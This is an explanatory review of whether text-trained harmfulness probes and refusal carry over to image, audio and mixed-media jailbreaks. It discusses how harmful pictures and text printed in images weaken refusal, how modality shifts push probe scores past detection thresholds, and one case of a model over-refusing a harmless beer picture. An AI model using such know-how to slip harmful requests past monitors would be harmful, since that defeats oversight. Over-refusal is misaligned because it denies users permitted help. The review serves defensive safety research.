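# Do harmfulness probes trained on text catch image, audio and mixed-media jailbreaks?

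## How harmfulness probes work, and how images and speech enter a language model

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a request is harmful from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the request. Companies that run large models want probes because safety training alone still lets some harmful requests through. They could have a second language model screen everything, but one of similar ability may double the cost. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the monitored model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests that would help a cyberattack. The best ones did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the screener, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google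 DeepMind now runs in the public version of Gemini.

The same team found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though both were typed text. A photograph or a recording is a bigger change than a longer prompt, and developers train most probes on typed text alone. Current models also accept images, speech and mixed media, so a user can try a jailbreak (an attempt to get an answer the model would normally refuse) through any of these. How well a text-trained probe detects the attempt depends a good deal on how the request enters the model.

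### One request in four forms

"Explain how to open my neighbour's front door without a key" can serve as a mild stand-in for a harmful request. A user can type this sentence or say it aloud. The user can also send a typographic image, a picture that contains the sentence as printed words, with a typed line asking the model to answer what the picture contains. Or the user can send a photo of a lock with picks in it and type something vague, like "how do I do this?" In that case no sentence states the request, and it is clear only from the photo and the question together.

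A tokenizer splits the typed sentence into about a dozen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a large table to get a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it, and the layer adds its result to the vector already there. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Because information only flows forwards, only the final position can draw on the whole prompt, including any picture or sound.

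An image reaches the same stack through a vision encoder and a projector. The encoder, a separate network, cuts the image into patches and turns them into feature vectors. The projector, a small trained component, converts these into vectors of the size the language model expects. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the projector has two layers and compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The resulting vectors then sit in the context like the embeddings of any other tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL also adds visual features from three depths of the encoder directly to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers.

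Speech enters in much the same way, through an audio encoder. The encoder in *OmniVinci* (2025) turns 30 seconds of sound into 3,000 short frames and then into 750 vectors, about 25 per second. The sentence about the neighbour's door takes perhaps four seconds to say, so it would become roughly a hundred vectors, compared with a dozen as text. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the encoder starts from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and a two-layer adapter projects its output. That model also receives a parallel stream of discrete audio tokens, which makes its sound input a little more like text.

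Image inputs can be longer still. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives settings that cap an image at 70 to 1,120 tokens. At the highest setting, a picture of a twelve-token sentence could fill more than ninety times as many positions as the sentence.

Length is probably a less important difference than which vectors are possible. Typed text can only produce vectors from the embedding table, which has 262,000 entries in Gemma 4. A projector usually has no such table and can output any vector. Typed prompts therefore train a probe only on activations that come from table entries, which doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on other activations.

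Some recent models drop the separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 feeds in image patches and 40-millisecond slices of sound after little more than a linear projection. Even so, pictures, sound and words mostly stay separate in the early layers. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, played recordings to this model while swapping the accompanying text and image, and compared the activations at the audio positions. These stayed nearly the same through the first 12 of 48 layers and diverged only after that. Keeping the modalities separate through those early layers also didn't reduce accuracy on questions that need both the image and the sound. In effect, the first quarter of the network does the encoder's job. A probe that read image positions there would therefore detect little beyond the lock itself, because the question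 "how do I do this?" would not yet have affected those activations.

### Safety that comes with the text model

Developers rarely build multimodal models from scratch. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) describes the usual recipe for speech, which is to attach a speech front end to a text model that has already had safety training. To add images in Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together. The projector thus learns to produce vectors that an existing text network can use, and whatever makes that network refuse typed requests is still there when it first receives images.

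There is fairly direct evidence that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, refuse harmful pictures using the same neurons that drive refusal of text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten of these models. They looked for single neurons that drive refusal by replacing each candidate's value with its average over safe requests and checking whether the model became less inclined to refuse. With typed requests, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, about one in ten thousand. When they silenced those neurons and showed the models harmful pictures with a neutral question, refusals fell by 20 percentage points on average. The same search using pictures found between zero and nine neurons, and silencing them had no consistent effect. Four of the ten models count as natively multimodal, so the result isn't limited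 to models whose image encoders were added late.

Refusal carries over unevenly from text to images, though. Li and colleagues also gave the models the same harmful intents in three of the four forms. The models refused 79 to 100% of typed requests, 62 to 100% when the request was written inside an image and a neutral typed line asked for the steps, and 10 to 93% when a harmful picture came with that same line. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate hardly changed across the three forms (99.6, 100 and 93.4%), while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's fell from 79.2 to 61.7 to 10.4%. The comparison somewhat favours text, because the researchers picked intents that models reliably refuse when typed. Still, it looks as if words inside an image get much of the protection that typed words get, and harmful pictures get less.

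All of this concerns refusal. A probe shares the same layers but does something different with them.

### The score, the direction and the place to read

Most of the probes in question are linear. Write *h* for an activation and *w* for a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

If the score *s* exceeds a threshold τ, the system flags the request. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that labelled harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. This is usually done by logistic regression, which also turns the score into a probability (a score of zero means one half). A few hundred examples can be enough. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score measures how far, and on which side, an activation lies. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear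 Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that an input can move the activation a long way in any direction perpendicular to *w* without changing the score, which matters a lot for images.

There is a still simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations over harmful prompts, average them over harmless ones, and subtract:

v = mean(h over harmful prompts) − mean(h over harmless prompts)

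Researchers usually rescale *v* to length one and use v·h as the score. This difference of means joins the centres of the two clouds and ignores their shape, whereas logistic regression can tilt the boundary to separate them better. The method is appealing because it works for any contrast. Comparing refused with accepted prompts gives a refusal direction, and comparing image inputs with text inputs of the same meaning gives the modality shift, the average displacement that comes from using an image at all. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured this shift in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* by replacing each image with a written caption, so that the members of a pair differed mainly in modality.

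Then there is the matter of which *h* to use, since a prompt has one for every token. Zou and colleagues take the last token. Tsatsos averages over the last eight. The basic probe in the Gemini work averages the score over every token in the prompt:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b

Averaging uses more of the input, but a long harmless passage can dilute a short harmful one, so Kramár and colleagues tried versions that take the highest-scoring tokens instead. Images make the dilution worse. If an image takes 280 tokens and the typed question takes 12, the question supplies about 4% of the average. Using only the last token avoids this but makes the probe depend on a single position. The projector has no natural last position to read, so Foo and Lee average over the audio frames there and use the last token only within the language model.

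Researchers also choose which layer to probe. Tsatsos picks it by held-out accuracy on typed prompts, and *OMNIGUARD* (2025) looks for layers whose representations are similar across languages and modalities.

### Good ranking, useless threshold

Three numbers describe how well a probe does. Recall is the share of harmful requests that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that score above it. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

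A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail as a detector. Suppose a probe gives three harmful typed requests the scores 2, 3 and 4, and three harmless ones −3, −2 and −1, with the threshold at zero. If attaching an image to all six shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but a large enough shift puts some requests on the wrong side of the threshold.

| Input | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
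|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 2, 3, 4 | −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| With image, scores 5 lower | −3, −2, −1 | −8, −7, −6 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| With image, scores 5 higher | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The ranking is perfect in every row. With the image attached, the probe either misses everything or flags everything.

If an image adds the same vector *m* to every activation, the new score is w·(h + m) + b, which equals the old score plus w·m. Every request's score shifts by the same constant, so the order of the requests stays the same, and anyone who can estimate *m* can subtract it. If *m* varies from one input to the next, the order can change, and a new threshold can't restore it. The problem is worst when *m* moves harmful requests towards the harmless side more than it moves harmless ones.

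Even within typed text, a threshold chosen on one set of prompts can fail on another. Tsatsos trained probes for four models on XSTest, a prompt set whose safe questions deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and chose the threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe ones. On toxic prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, that threshold caught only 19 to 34%. At their default threshold of zero, the same probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Poorer ranking explains part of the drop in recall, since AUROC on OR-Bench was only 0.67 to 0.84, but recall fell far more than those figures would suggest.

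A deployed probe also has to work at low false-alarm rates. Flagging 1% of a million harmless requests means ten thousand interruptions, so operators choose strict thresholds, and the Gemini team weighted false alarms most heavily when setting theirs. Better overall ranking of requests doesn't necessarily improve detection at those thresholds. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appends a short classification instruction to each request before the probe reads the activations. Asking for a classification improved the ranking even when the class names were meaningless. Naming the real classes, malicious and benign, separately improved recall at low false-alarm rates.

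Some systems use a probe as the first stage of a cascade. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, the probe decides the cases with clearly high or low scores and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests in one setting, to a language model. If an image pushed the scores of harmful requests below the lower cut-off, the probe would classify them as harmless without passing them to the stronger model.

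### Four ways to run the test

Published results on probes and modalities come from four different experiments, and headlines tend to mix them up.

1. Text to text: train on typed prompts and test on other typed prompts. This gives the baseline.
2. Zero-shot transfer: take the text-trained probe and apply it to images or speech with no change, ideally including its threshold.
3. Corrected transfer: take the same probe, estimate the modality shift from neutral images or sounds, such as blank pictures or unrelated photos, and subtract it or move the threshold. Nobody needs harmful examples in the new modality.
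4. In-modality training: collect labelled images or recordings and train a new probe on them.

Only zero-shot and corrected transfer test a text-trained probe on something other than text. In-modality training instead tests whether the activations contain a usable signal at all. If the image and text signals lie along different directions, a probe trained on images can reach 0.95 on images while a text-trained probe is at chance.

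High scores from in-modality training may also reflect how the dataset was assembled. In Li and colleagues' image set, one source supplied 82.5% of the harmful images and the safe images came entirely from other collections, so a classifier could score well by learning what each collection looks like. This seems to have affected their visual neurons, because silencing them cut refusals by 3 to 40 points on held-out images from the same set but had almost no effect on images from outside it. Zou and colleagues' comparison is less exposed to this problem because they ran text-to-text, zero-shot transfer and in-modality training on the same matched pairs of images and captions.

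### Represented, readable, refused

Suppose the model gives the user instructions for getting through the neighbour's door. Its activations may not have marked the request as harmful, or they may have marked it along a direction that the text-trained probe doesn't measure. Or the probe would have flagged the request and the model answered anyway, which is the case where a probe is useful. It therefore helps to distinguish whether the model represents the harm, whether a given probe can detect it, and whether the model refuses.

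The refusal direction is often mistaken for a harmfulness detector. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made it famous by showing that adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse even to list the health benefits of yoga. The paper computed the direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions. A safety-trained model mostly refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly coincide in this data.

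In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the models' activations for these requests grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers also asked a model whether a request about making a cake could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that the two directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular.

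Other models give similar figures. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds at most 0.10 at any layer of a multilingual model. But the separation may depend on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the directions close together around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies measure slightly different things. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* uses the change in activation that accompanies a refusal, while *HARC* uses a difference of means. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that a harmfulness probe and a refusal direction are interchangeable, or that they are always distinct.

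This affects which token position a probe should read. Most probes read the last position of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. A probe trained there may partly detect the coming refusal. If so, a picture that weakens refusal would also lower the probe's score, even if the harm is still clearly represented elsewhere. For typed text, the obvious fix is to read at the end of the instruction. With a picture, it is less clear where that is. The standard input order for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is text, then images, then audio, so the last token of the user's content can be a patch of the picture.

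A model doesn't necessarily act on a signal that a probe can read, either. In the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from benign recordings at layer 8 with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Yet removing that direction at layer 8 barely changed the model's leaning towards refusal, with about a seventieth of the effect that the same operation had at layer 16. They caution that the near-perfect score probably reflects phrasing in part, because their benign prompts came from templates and the harmful ones didn't.

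## The gap between image and text representations, and why refusal weakens across it

Models often refuse a harmful picture less readily than a sentence with the same content, and most explanations start from the modality gap. Researchers use this term both for the separation between a model's activations for a picture and its activations for text with the same meaning, and for the drop in performance when a picture replaces the text. A model could have either without the other, and neither measures safety. The usual argument is that safety training taught the model to refuse when its activations are typical of harmful text, and that harmful pictures produce activations too far from those to trigger refusal. If that were right, a text-trained probe would probably miss harmful pictures for the same reason.

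The argument depends on where a picture's content is at each layer, and several groups have measured this.

### Image tokens from the first layer to the last

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) tracks image and text tokens through PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model from Google whose language part has 18 layers. The model turns a 448-by-448-pixel picture into 1,024 image tokens. The team used 100 to 200 pictures, mostly with the question "How many objects are in the image?"

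The image tokens already carried much meaning when they entered the language model. The patches most similar to one showing a blueberry in a fruit bowl were visually related parts of the picture, whereas the embedding table entries most similar to the typed word "car" were mostly variants of the word, followed by meaningless fragments. This makes sense, because the vision encoder has already processed the whole picture, while a table entry is the same in every sentence. But the evidence for pictures comes from a few hand-picked patches, and patches of the same fruit also share a colour, so their similarity may not reflect meaning alone.

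The image tokens then changed little from layer to layer, with cosine similarity between neighbouring layers staying high through the first ten layers and falling to about 0.91 around layer 14. At layer 7 the text activations changed sharply while the image activations hardly changed. Both changed most in the last three layers. Small changes between neighbouring layers can still add up to a large one, however. A vector that turns by ten degrees at each of nine layers has a similarity of 0.98 at every step but can end up at a right angle to its original direction.

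A more direct test is activation patching, which means copying activations from one place in the model over those in another and checking how the output changes. Shanbhag and colleagues copied the image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, so the image skipped the layers in between. They measured the change in output by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities for the next word stay the same. The average was 0.20 for image tokens, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to text tokens. Results were similar in Qwen2-VL-2B (0.01 for image tokens and 11.36 for text) and PaliGemma2-10B (0.28 and about 41).

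The researchers conclude that image activations stay nearly the same through the network. But the comparison with text is uneven, because patching the text tokens also overwrites the final position, which the model uses directly to produce the next word. Image positions matter only if later positions still read them. The small effect could therefore mean that the image activations hardly changed, or that the last layers hardly use them. When the researchers pasted the early image activations into the middle layers instead, the output changed more (0.89), as expected if the middle layers do much of the reading. But the final token's attention to the image peaked at layer 16, so some reading seems to happen late.

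Text positions take in most of the image information well after the first layers. This is consistent with Harwath and colleagues' finding for sound in Gemma 4, where the first quarter of the network kept the modalities apart. The timing varies between models. In PaliGemma2-10B, the image and text updates became similar in size only around layer 25 of 42.

### Different components, similar results at the question

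Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested whether a model uses the same components for images as for text. They wrote five kinds of question in matching text and image versions, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in an image, and gave them to Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that reproduced at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

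On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance. The overlap depended on position:

- At the data (the image itself, or the text that replaces it) there was almost none.
- At the question, which had nearly the same words in both versions, it was 12%.
- At the last token, where the model starts its answer, it was 38%.

Circuits with little overlap can still do similar work. The researchers tested this by swapping parts of the circuits. Components that processed the question after a text could replace those that processed it after a picture with little loss in performance, and the same was true of components at the last token. Swapping the components at the data positions, where the model reads the picture or text itself, reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components. So the models process pictures and texts quite differently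 at first, then do something similar with the results. This is mildly encouraging for a text-trained probe that reads the last token, but discouraging for one that reads the image positions.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared each image token with the tokens of the matching text at the same layer. The similarity rose with depth, but in most cases it became high only after later positions had already taken in the image information they use. The rise may partly come from changes in the text tokens, which would help reconcile it with the finding that image tokens start out with rich meaning and barely change. If text tokens need several layers to build up their meaning, they'll grow more similar to the image tokens even if the image tokens don't change.

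But the image tokens do seem to change in useful ways as they pass through the layers. The team ran each picture through the model once, saved the image activations from a late layer, and pasted them into an earlier layer on a second run. This back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap to text. For Gemma-3 on the counting task, moving activations from layer 36 to layer 5 worked best.

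Part of the gain could come from the extra computation, since the image passes through some layers twice. To check this, the researchers also back-patched the text versions, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. That supports their view that image content reaches a text-like form too late. The average gain is somewhat inflated because it uses the best pair of layers for each model and task. Gains also varied widely, from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts about people and landmarks to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene.

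### Models that learn pictures and text together

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap in Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch to produce both text and images, than in four models built on an existing text model. In Chameleon, the cosine similarity between image and text activations stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it began at about 0.2 and fell to zero. In LLaVA-OneVision, which starts from a text model, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When the team grouped activations by closeness, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one modality, at all depths.

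These two models can still answer questions about pictures, so the image content must reach the text. Much of it goes through a single token, the marker for the end of the image. When Serra and colleagues blocked the text positions from reading this marker, Chameleon-7B's score on a standard set of visual questions (VQAv2) fell from 0.51 to 0.25. Blocking all the image tokens but not the marker lowered it only to 0.40. The difference was larger for captions, where the score fell from 0.48 to 0.04 without the marker and to 0.27 without the image tokens. Emu3 relied more on the marker for captions and more on the image tokens for questions. LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.80 with or without the marker, and zero when the text couldn't read the image tokens.

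The marker can also change the model's output. The researchers copied its activation from a run on a picture of one animal into a run on a picture of another. Chameleon's output then favoured the first animal about 90% of the time, and Emu3's did so about 75% of the time. The same operation had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

You can't tell from the label "natively multimodal" which kind of model you have, though. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images, but they started from text models, and they spread image content over many tokens as LLaVA-OneVision does. Gemma-3 was trained on images and text together but produces only text, and Nikankin and colleagues found its image tokens similar to the matching text through most of the network. The two teams measured similarity in different ways, so their numbers aren't comparable. Serra and colleagues suspect that the single gate results from the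 combination of training from scratch, having to generate images, and using an image encoder that captures local detail rather than meaning, but they didn't vary these one at a time.

### What a picture costs in accuracy

A separation between activations matters mainly because models generally understand pictures less well than text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures of those things. The final set has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models did worse with pictures, by an average of 19.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones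 tested, and their gaps may well be smaller.

Two controls help to show where the loss comes from. The first kept the original wording and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point in all nine models tested, so the extra tokens weren't the problem. The second replaced each word with an image of the word itself. Seven of the nine models lost only 0.4 to 7 points, well under a third of their loss with ordinary pictures. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 92.5% to 90.6% with pictures of words and to 76.1% with pictures of things. The other two models, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, lost nearly as much with pictures of words as with pictures of things.

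Most of these models, then, seem to have trouble mainly with connecting a picture of a thing to the concept. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models refuse harmful words inside an image more reliably than harmful pictures. A model that doesn't recognise the lock picks in a photo can't refuse because of them, and no probe could detect them from its activations.

Sometimes the picture is a poor substitute for the word. Two people, one of them an author, picked the intended concept from four options for 92% and 89% of 213 sampled pictures. Pictures retrieved from a web collection gave accuracies 4.6 points lower on average than generated ones, apparently because the retrieved pictures contained more distracting detail.

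### The early evidence on refusal

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to connect the gap to safety, in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a LLaVA model caption each one. They then gave a model either the picture or the caption and told it to describe the toxic content. LLaMA-2-7B judged whether each answer was toxic, and non-toxic answers counted as successful defences. The table gives the lowest and highest defence success rates across the seven categories.

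| Vision-language model | Caption, original text model | Caption, vision-language model | Picture, vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12–52% | 12–52% | 0.2–2% |
| InstructBLIP | 8–39% | 7–39% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36–89% | 34–89% | 1.5–5.7% |

Learning to process images had hardly changed how the models handled text, but their existing protection didn't extend to images. These models are old, and Li and colleagues' results for newer ones show that the near-zero rates are no longer typical.

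Xu and colleagues next looked for the layers where refusal of text begins. They took the activation at the last token after each layer *j* and converted it into word probabilities, as if that layer were the final one. Then they compared each layer with the one before:

D_j(word) = log [ P_j(word) / P_{j−1}(word) ]

The start of refusal was defined as the first layer where a word like "sorry" gained more than any other word. In each model, these starting points fell within a limited band of layers. Attention from the last token to toxic words was also highest in this band, and blocking that attention reduced refusals more there than elsewhere. However, the prompt included an instruction to begin with "Sorry but I cannot" if the input was toxic. The band may therefore show where a model carries out that instruction, which isn't necessarily where it would refuse without it.

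In the same band, a picture's average activation wasn't very similar to its caption's. The researchers call the similarity too low because CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, scores the same pairs higher. CLIP's score is a weak benchmark, since cosine similarities from different networks aren't on a common scale.

Their next test was an intervention. They averaged the caption's activations at one layer and added the result to every image token at that layer:

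image token k ← image token k + mean(caption tokens)

The models then refused more pictures, especially when the addition took place in the refusal band. Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that poor alignment between image and text had caused the missing refusals. But the addition also gives the model the harmful caption. If a text-trained probe with weights *w* averaged over those tokens, its score would rise by w·mean(caption tokens), even if the picture were blank. So the test shows that the refusal mechanism still works with an image present if it receives a text-like signal. It doesn't show whether the picture's own activations lacked information about the harm or carried it in another form. Adding captions of harmless pictures, or adding harmful captions to harmless pictures, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

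### Training the gap away

If distance between the modalities causes the problem, then training a model to reduce it should make the model safer. Xu and colleagues tried this with a method called TGA, for text-guided alignment. For each training image they generated a caption and also retrieved a related text from a large collection. At every layer, the training loss then included

−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

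where *I*, *C* and *R* are the average activations for the image, its caption and the retrieved text. The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second penalises the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is.

The resulting model, built on the same text model as LLaVA-1.6, had success rates of 9 to 31% on toxic pictures without any safety training on images. On average, this was about three-fifths of the text model's rate on the captions. General ability stayed about the same.

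One reason for caution is that the retrieval collection included 5,000 toxic texts, so a harmful picture could bring a harmful sentence into the prompt. Removing the retrieved text reduced the benefit, though the model still beat the LLaVA-1.5 baseline. Another reason is that the model refused to describe a man drinking a beer. A measure that counts this as a success rewards over-refusal, and the main results don't include a refusal rate on harmless pictures.

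Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, compared existing models before trying to change one. They measured the gap by treating the image tokens and text tokens at each layer as two clouds of points, calculating how much the clouds differ in centre and spread, and taking the logarithm of the total across layers. They then gave the models 750 harmful typed prompts, each with a related picture from the web, and counted unsafe answers.

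Models with a larger gap answered unsafely more often, with a correlation of 0.71. The gap after pretraining, when the projector learns to feed images to a frozen language model, predicted unsafe answers slightly better (0.78). It also correlated at 0.93 with the gap in the finished model, so most of the differences between models seem to arise early. But the comparison covers only about five models. If each contributes one point, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.88 to pass the usual significance test. The models also differ in their training data and methods, which could affect both the gap and safety.

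The training experiment is better evidence. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to pretraining, equal to the average squared distance between every image token *v* and every text token *t* at the input to the language model:

L = L_caption + α · mean over all pairs of ‖v − t‖²

This method, called REGAP, cut unsafe answers in LLaVA-1.5 from 50.4% to 44.8%, averaged over seven kinds of test. The corresponding text-only average was 12.4%, so REGAP recovered about 15% of the safety lost by adding images. Results varied a lot between tests. With the related web pictures, unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, a benchmark that puts the request into the image as words, they barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%.

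REGAP lowered the average more in two other models, both of which the team trained on reduced data. In ShareGPT4V, the average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and the FigStep figure fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. In MiniGPT-4, the average fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, but it covers only three tests because the model couldn't follow the instructions in most of them.

### How far the causal claim holds

These results support the claim that bringing images closer to text can make a model safer, but they don't show that distance is the main cause of weak refusal. REGAP leaves most of the loss in place for LLaVA. Applying the penalty to the first three layers or to the last layer, instead of the input, gave much smaller improvements on web pictures and slightly more unsafe answers on generated ones. Training with a penalty also changes more than the distance. LLaVA with REGAP scored about a point lower on general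 benchmarks, so the projector had changed in other ways.

The two safety studies also concern different failures. Xu and colleagues put the harm in the picture, whereas in the main test by Yang and colleagues the harm was in the typed prompt and the picture only accompanied it. LLaVA's text model answered 26.1% of those prompts unsafely, and the vision-language model answered 68.3% unsafely with a picture attached. Since the harmful words were still in the prompt, the picture must have changed how the model handled them rather than hidden the harm. ShiftDC, a method from Zou and colleagues, corrects for this kind of shift while the model runs.

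A caption also may not mean the same thing as its picture. A caption names one thing in a scene, and the word "gun" may be enough to trigger a refusal. With the picture, the model has to find the gun among everything else. Some of the difference between captions and pictures could therefore come from poor recognition, as in *TokenSwap*.

Poor recognition can't fully explain why refusal weakens. The captions in the study by Xu and colleagues came from a model in the same LLaVA family as one of those they tested. In their examples, the tested models also described the pictures accurately, down to the probable calibre of the bullets beside a revolver. These models could evidently describe the dangerous object, but they still didn't refuse. The content may have reached the last token only after the layers where refusal normally starts. Nikankin and colleagues used back-patching to give models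 earlier access to image content, which helped them answer ordinary questions. Doing the same with harmful pictures and counting refusals would test the timing explanation more directly.

Another possibility is that the models recognised the gun but didn't treat describing it as harmful, which seems reasonable. Most of these pictures show ordinary objects and contain no request for dangerous help. A refusal to describe a cigarette is weak evidence of whether the model can tell that someone wants instructions for a crime.

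### Where a probe would have to look

None of these teams trained a harmfulness probe, so we are partly inferring what their results mean for probes. If a user sends the photo of a lock with picks in it, followed by "how do I do this?", what a probe could find depends on the position and layer it reads.

| Position | Early layers | Middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, model built on a text model | The lock and picks, in a form unlike text | The lock and picks, often in a more text-like form |
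| End-of-image marker, Chameleon | Little at first | Much of what the model will use from the picture |
| Last token of the prompt | Mainly the typed question | The question together with what the model has drawn from the picture |

If the photo comes before the question, the image tokens usually can't attend to the question at any layer. Shanbhag and colleagues measured exactly zero attention from image tokens to the text in Qwen2-VL-2B. A probe on those image tokens could learn that the photo contains lock picks, but harmless photos, such as those in a locksmith's catalogue, contain them too.

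A layer chosen using typed prompts may be too early for prompts that include an image, and tests on typed prompts wouldn't reveal this. In a typed prompt, all the words are present from the start, and a probe may do well at a fairly early layer. At that same layer, the last token may have received little information from the image. The probe would then score "how do I do this?" as harmless, as it would be without the image, even if the model combines the two a few layers later. *OMNIGUARD*'s method for choosing a layer at least takes this problem into account.

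The last layers are probably not ideal either. Shanbhag and colleagues found that text activations change sharply there, which they attribute to the model preparing its next word. A last-token probe in these layers is therefore more likely to be partly detecting the model's upcoming answer.

A harmful picture may get a low score because its content hasn't yet reached the position and layer the probe reads. Scoring the same pictures at every layer can help check this. If the score rises at later layers, the original probe was reading too early, while a score that stays low throughout makes timing a less likely explanation.

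## What a text-trained probe sees when an image is added

In the most direct test, Zou and colleagues trained linear probes on text and applied them unchanged to requests that included an image. They trained a separate probe for each layer of two vision-language models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Probes in the middle layers correctly classified about 90% of text requests and about 60% of requests with images, where guessing would get 50%.

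### A picture or its caption

The harmful requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts the harmful part of each request in an image. A typical request asks how to make "this product" and shows a bomb. The team sampled 160 requests from eight clearly harmful topics, such as fraud and malware, and left out five others, such as financial advice, because models rarely refuse those even as text. Each request came with three kinds of image: a generated picture, the harmful keywords written out, and a picture with the keywords added. For the safe class, the team took 160 ordinary questions about photos from LLaVA-Instruct-80k and made the same three versions of each.

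The researchers made the text versions by having the tested model caption each image with the user's request in view, then replacing the image with the caption. For example, "How do I do this?" with a photo of a lock with picks in it would become the same question plus a sentence describing the photo. They trained the probes on the last-token activations for 128 requests in each class and kept the other 32 for testing.

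| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | About 90% |
| Text | Image and text | About 60% |
| Image and text | Image and text | About 65% |

The text-trained probes classified about 95% of the safe image requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Used as detectors, they would catch about 30% of harmful requests and raise false alarms on about 5% of safe ones. With equal numbers in each class, their accuracy would be (95 + 30) / 2, or 62.5%, which is close to the reported 60%.

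Training the probe on images barely improved its accuracy, from 60% to 65%, and with only 32 test requests per class, that difference could easily be chance. If harm were as clear with images as with text but lay along another direction, the new training should have found that direction. Safe and harmful image requests also stayed mixed together in the deeper layers, so the low accuracy doesn't seem to come from reading too early a layer. The training set was small for a probe with several thousand weights, although it was large enough to train one on the captions.

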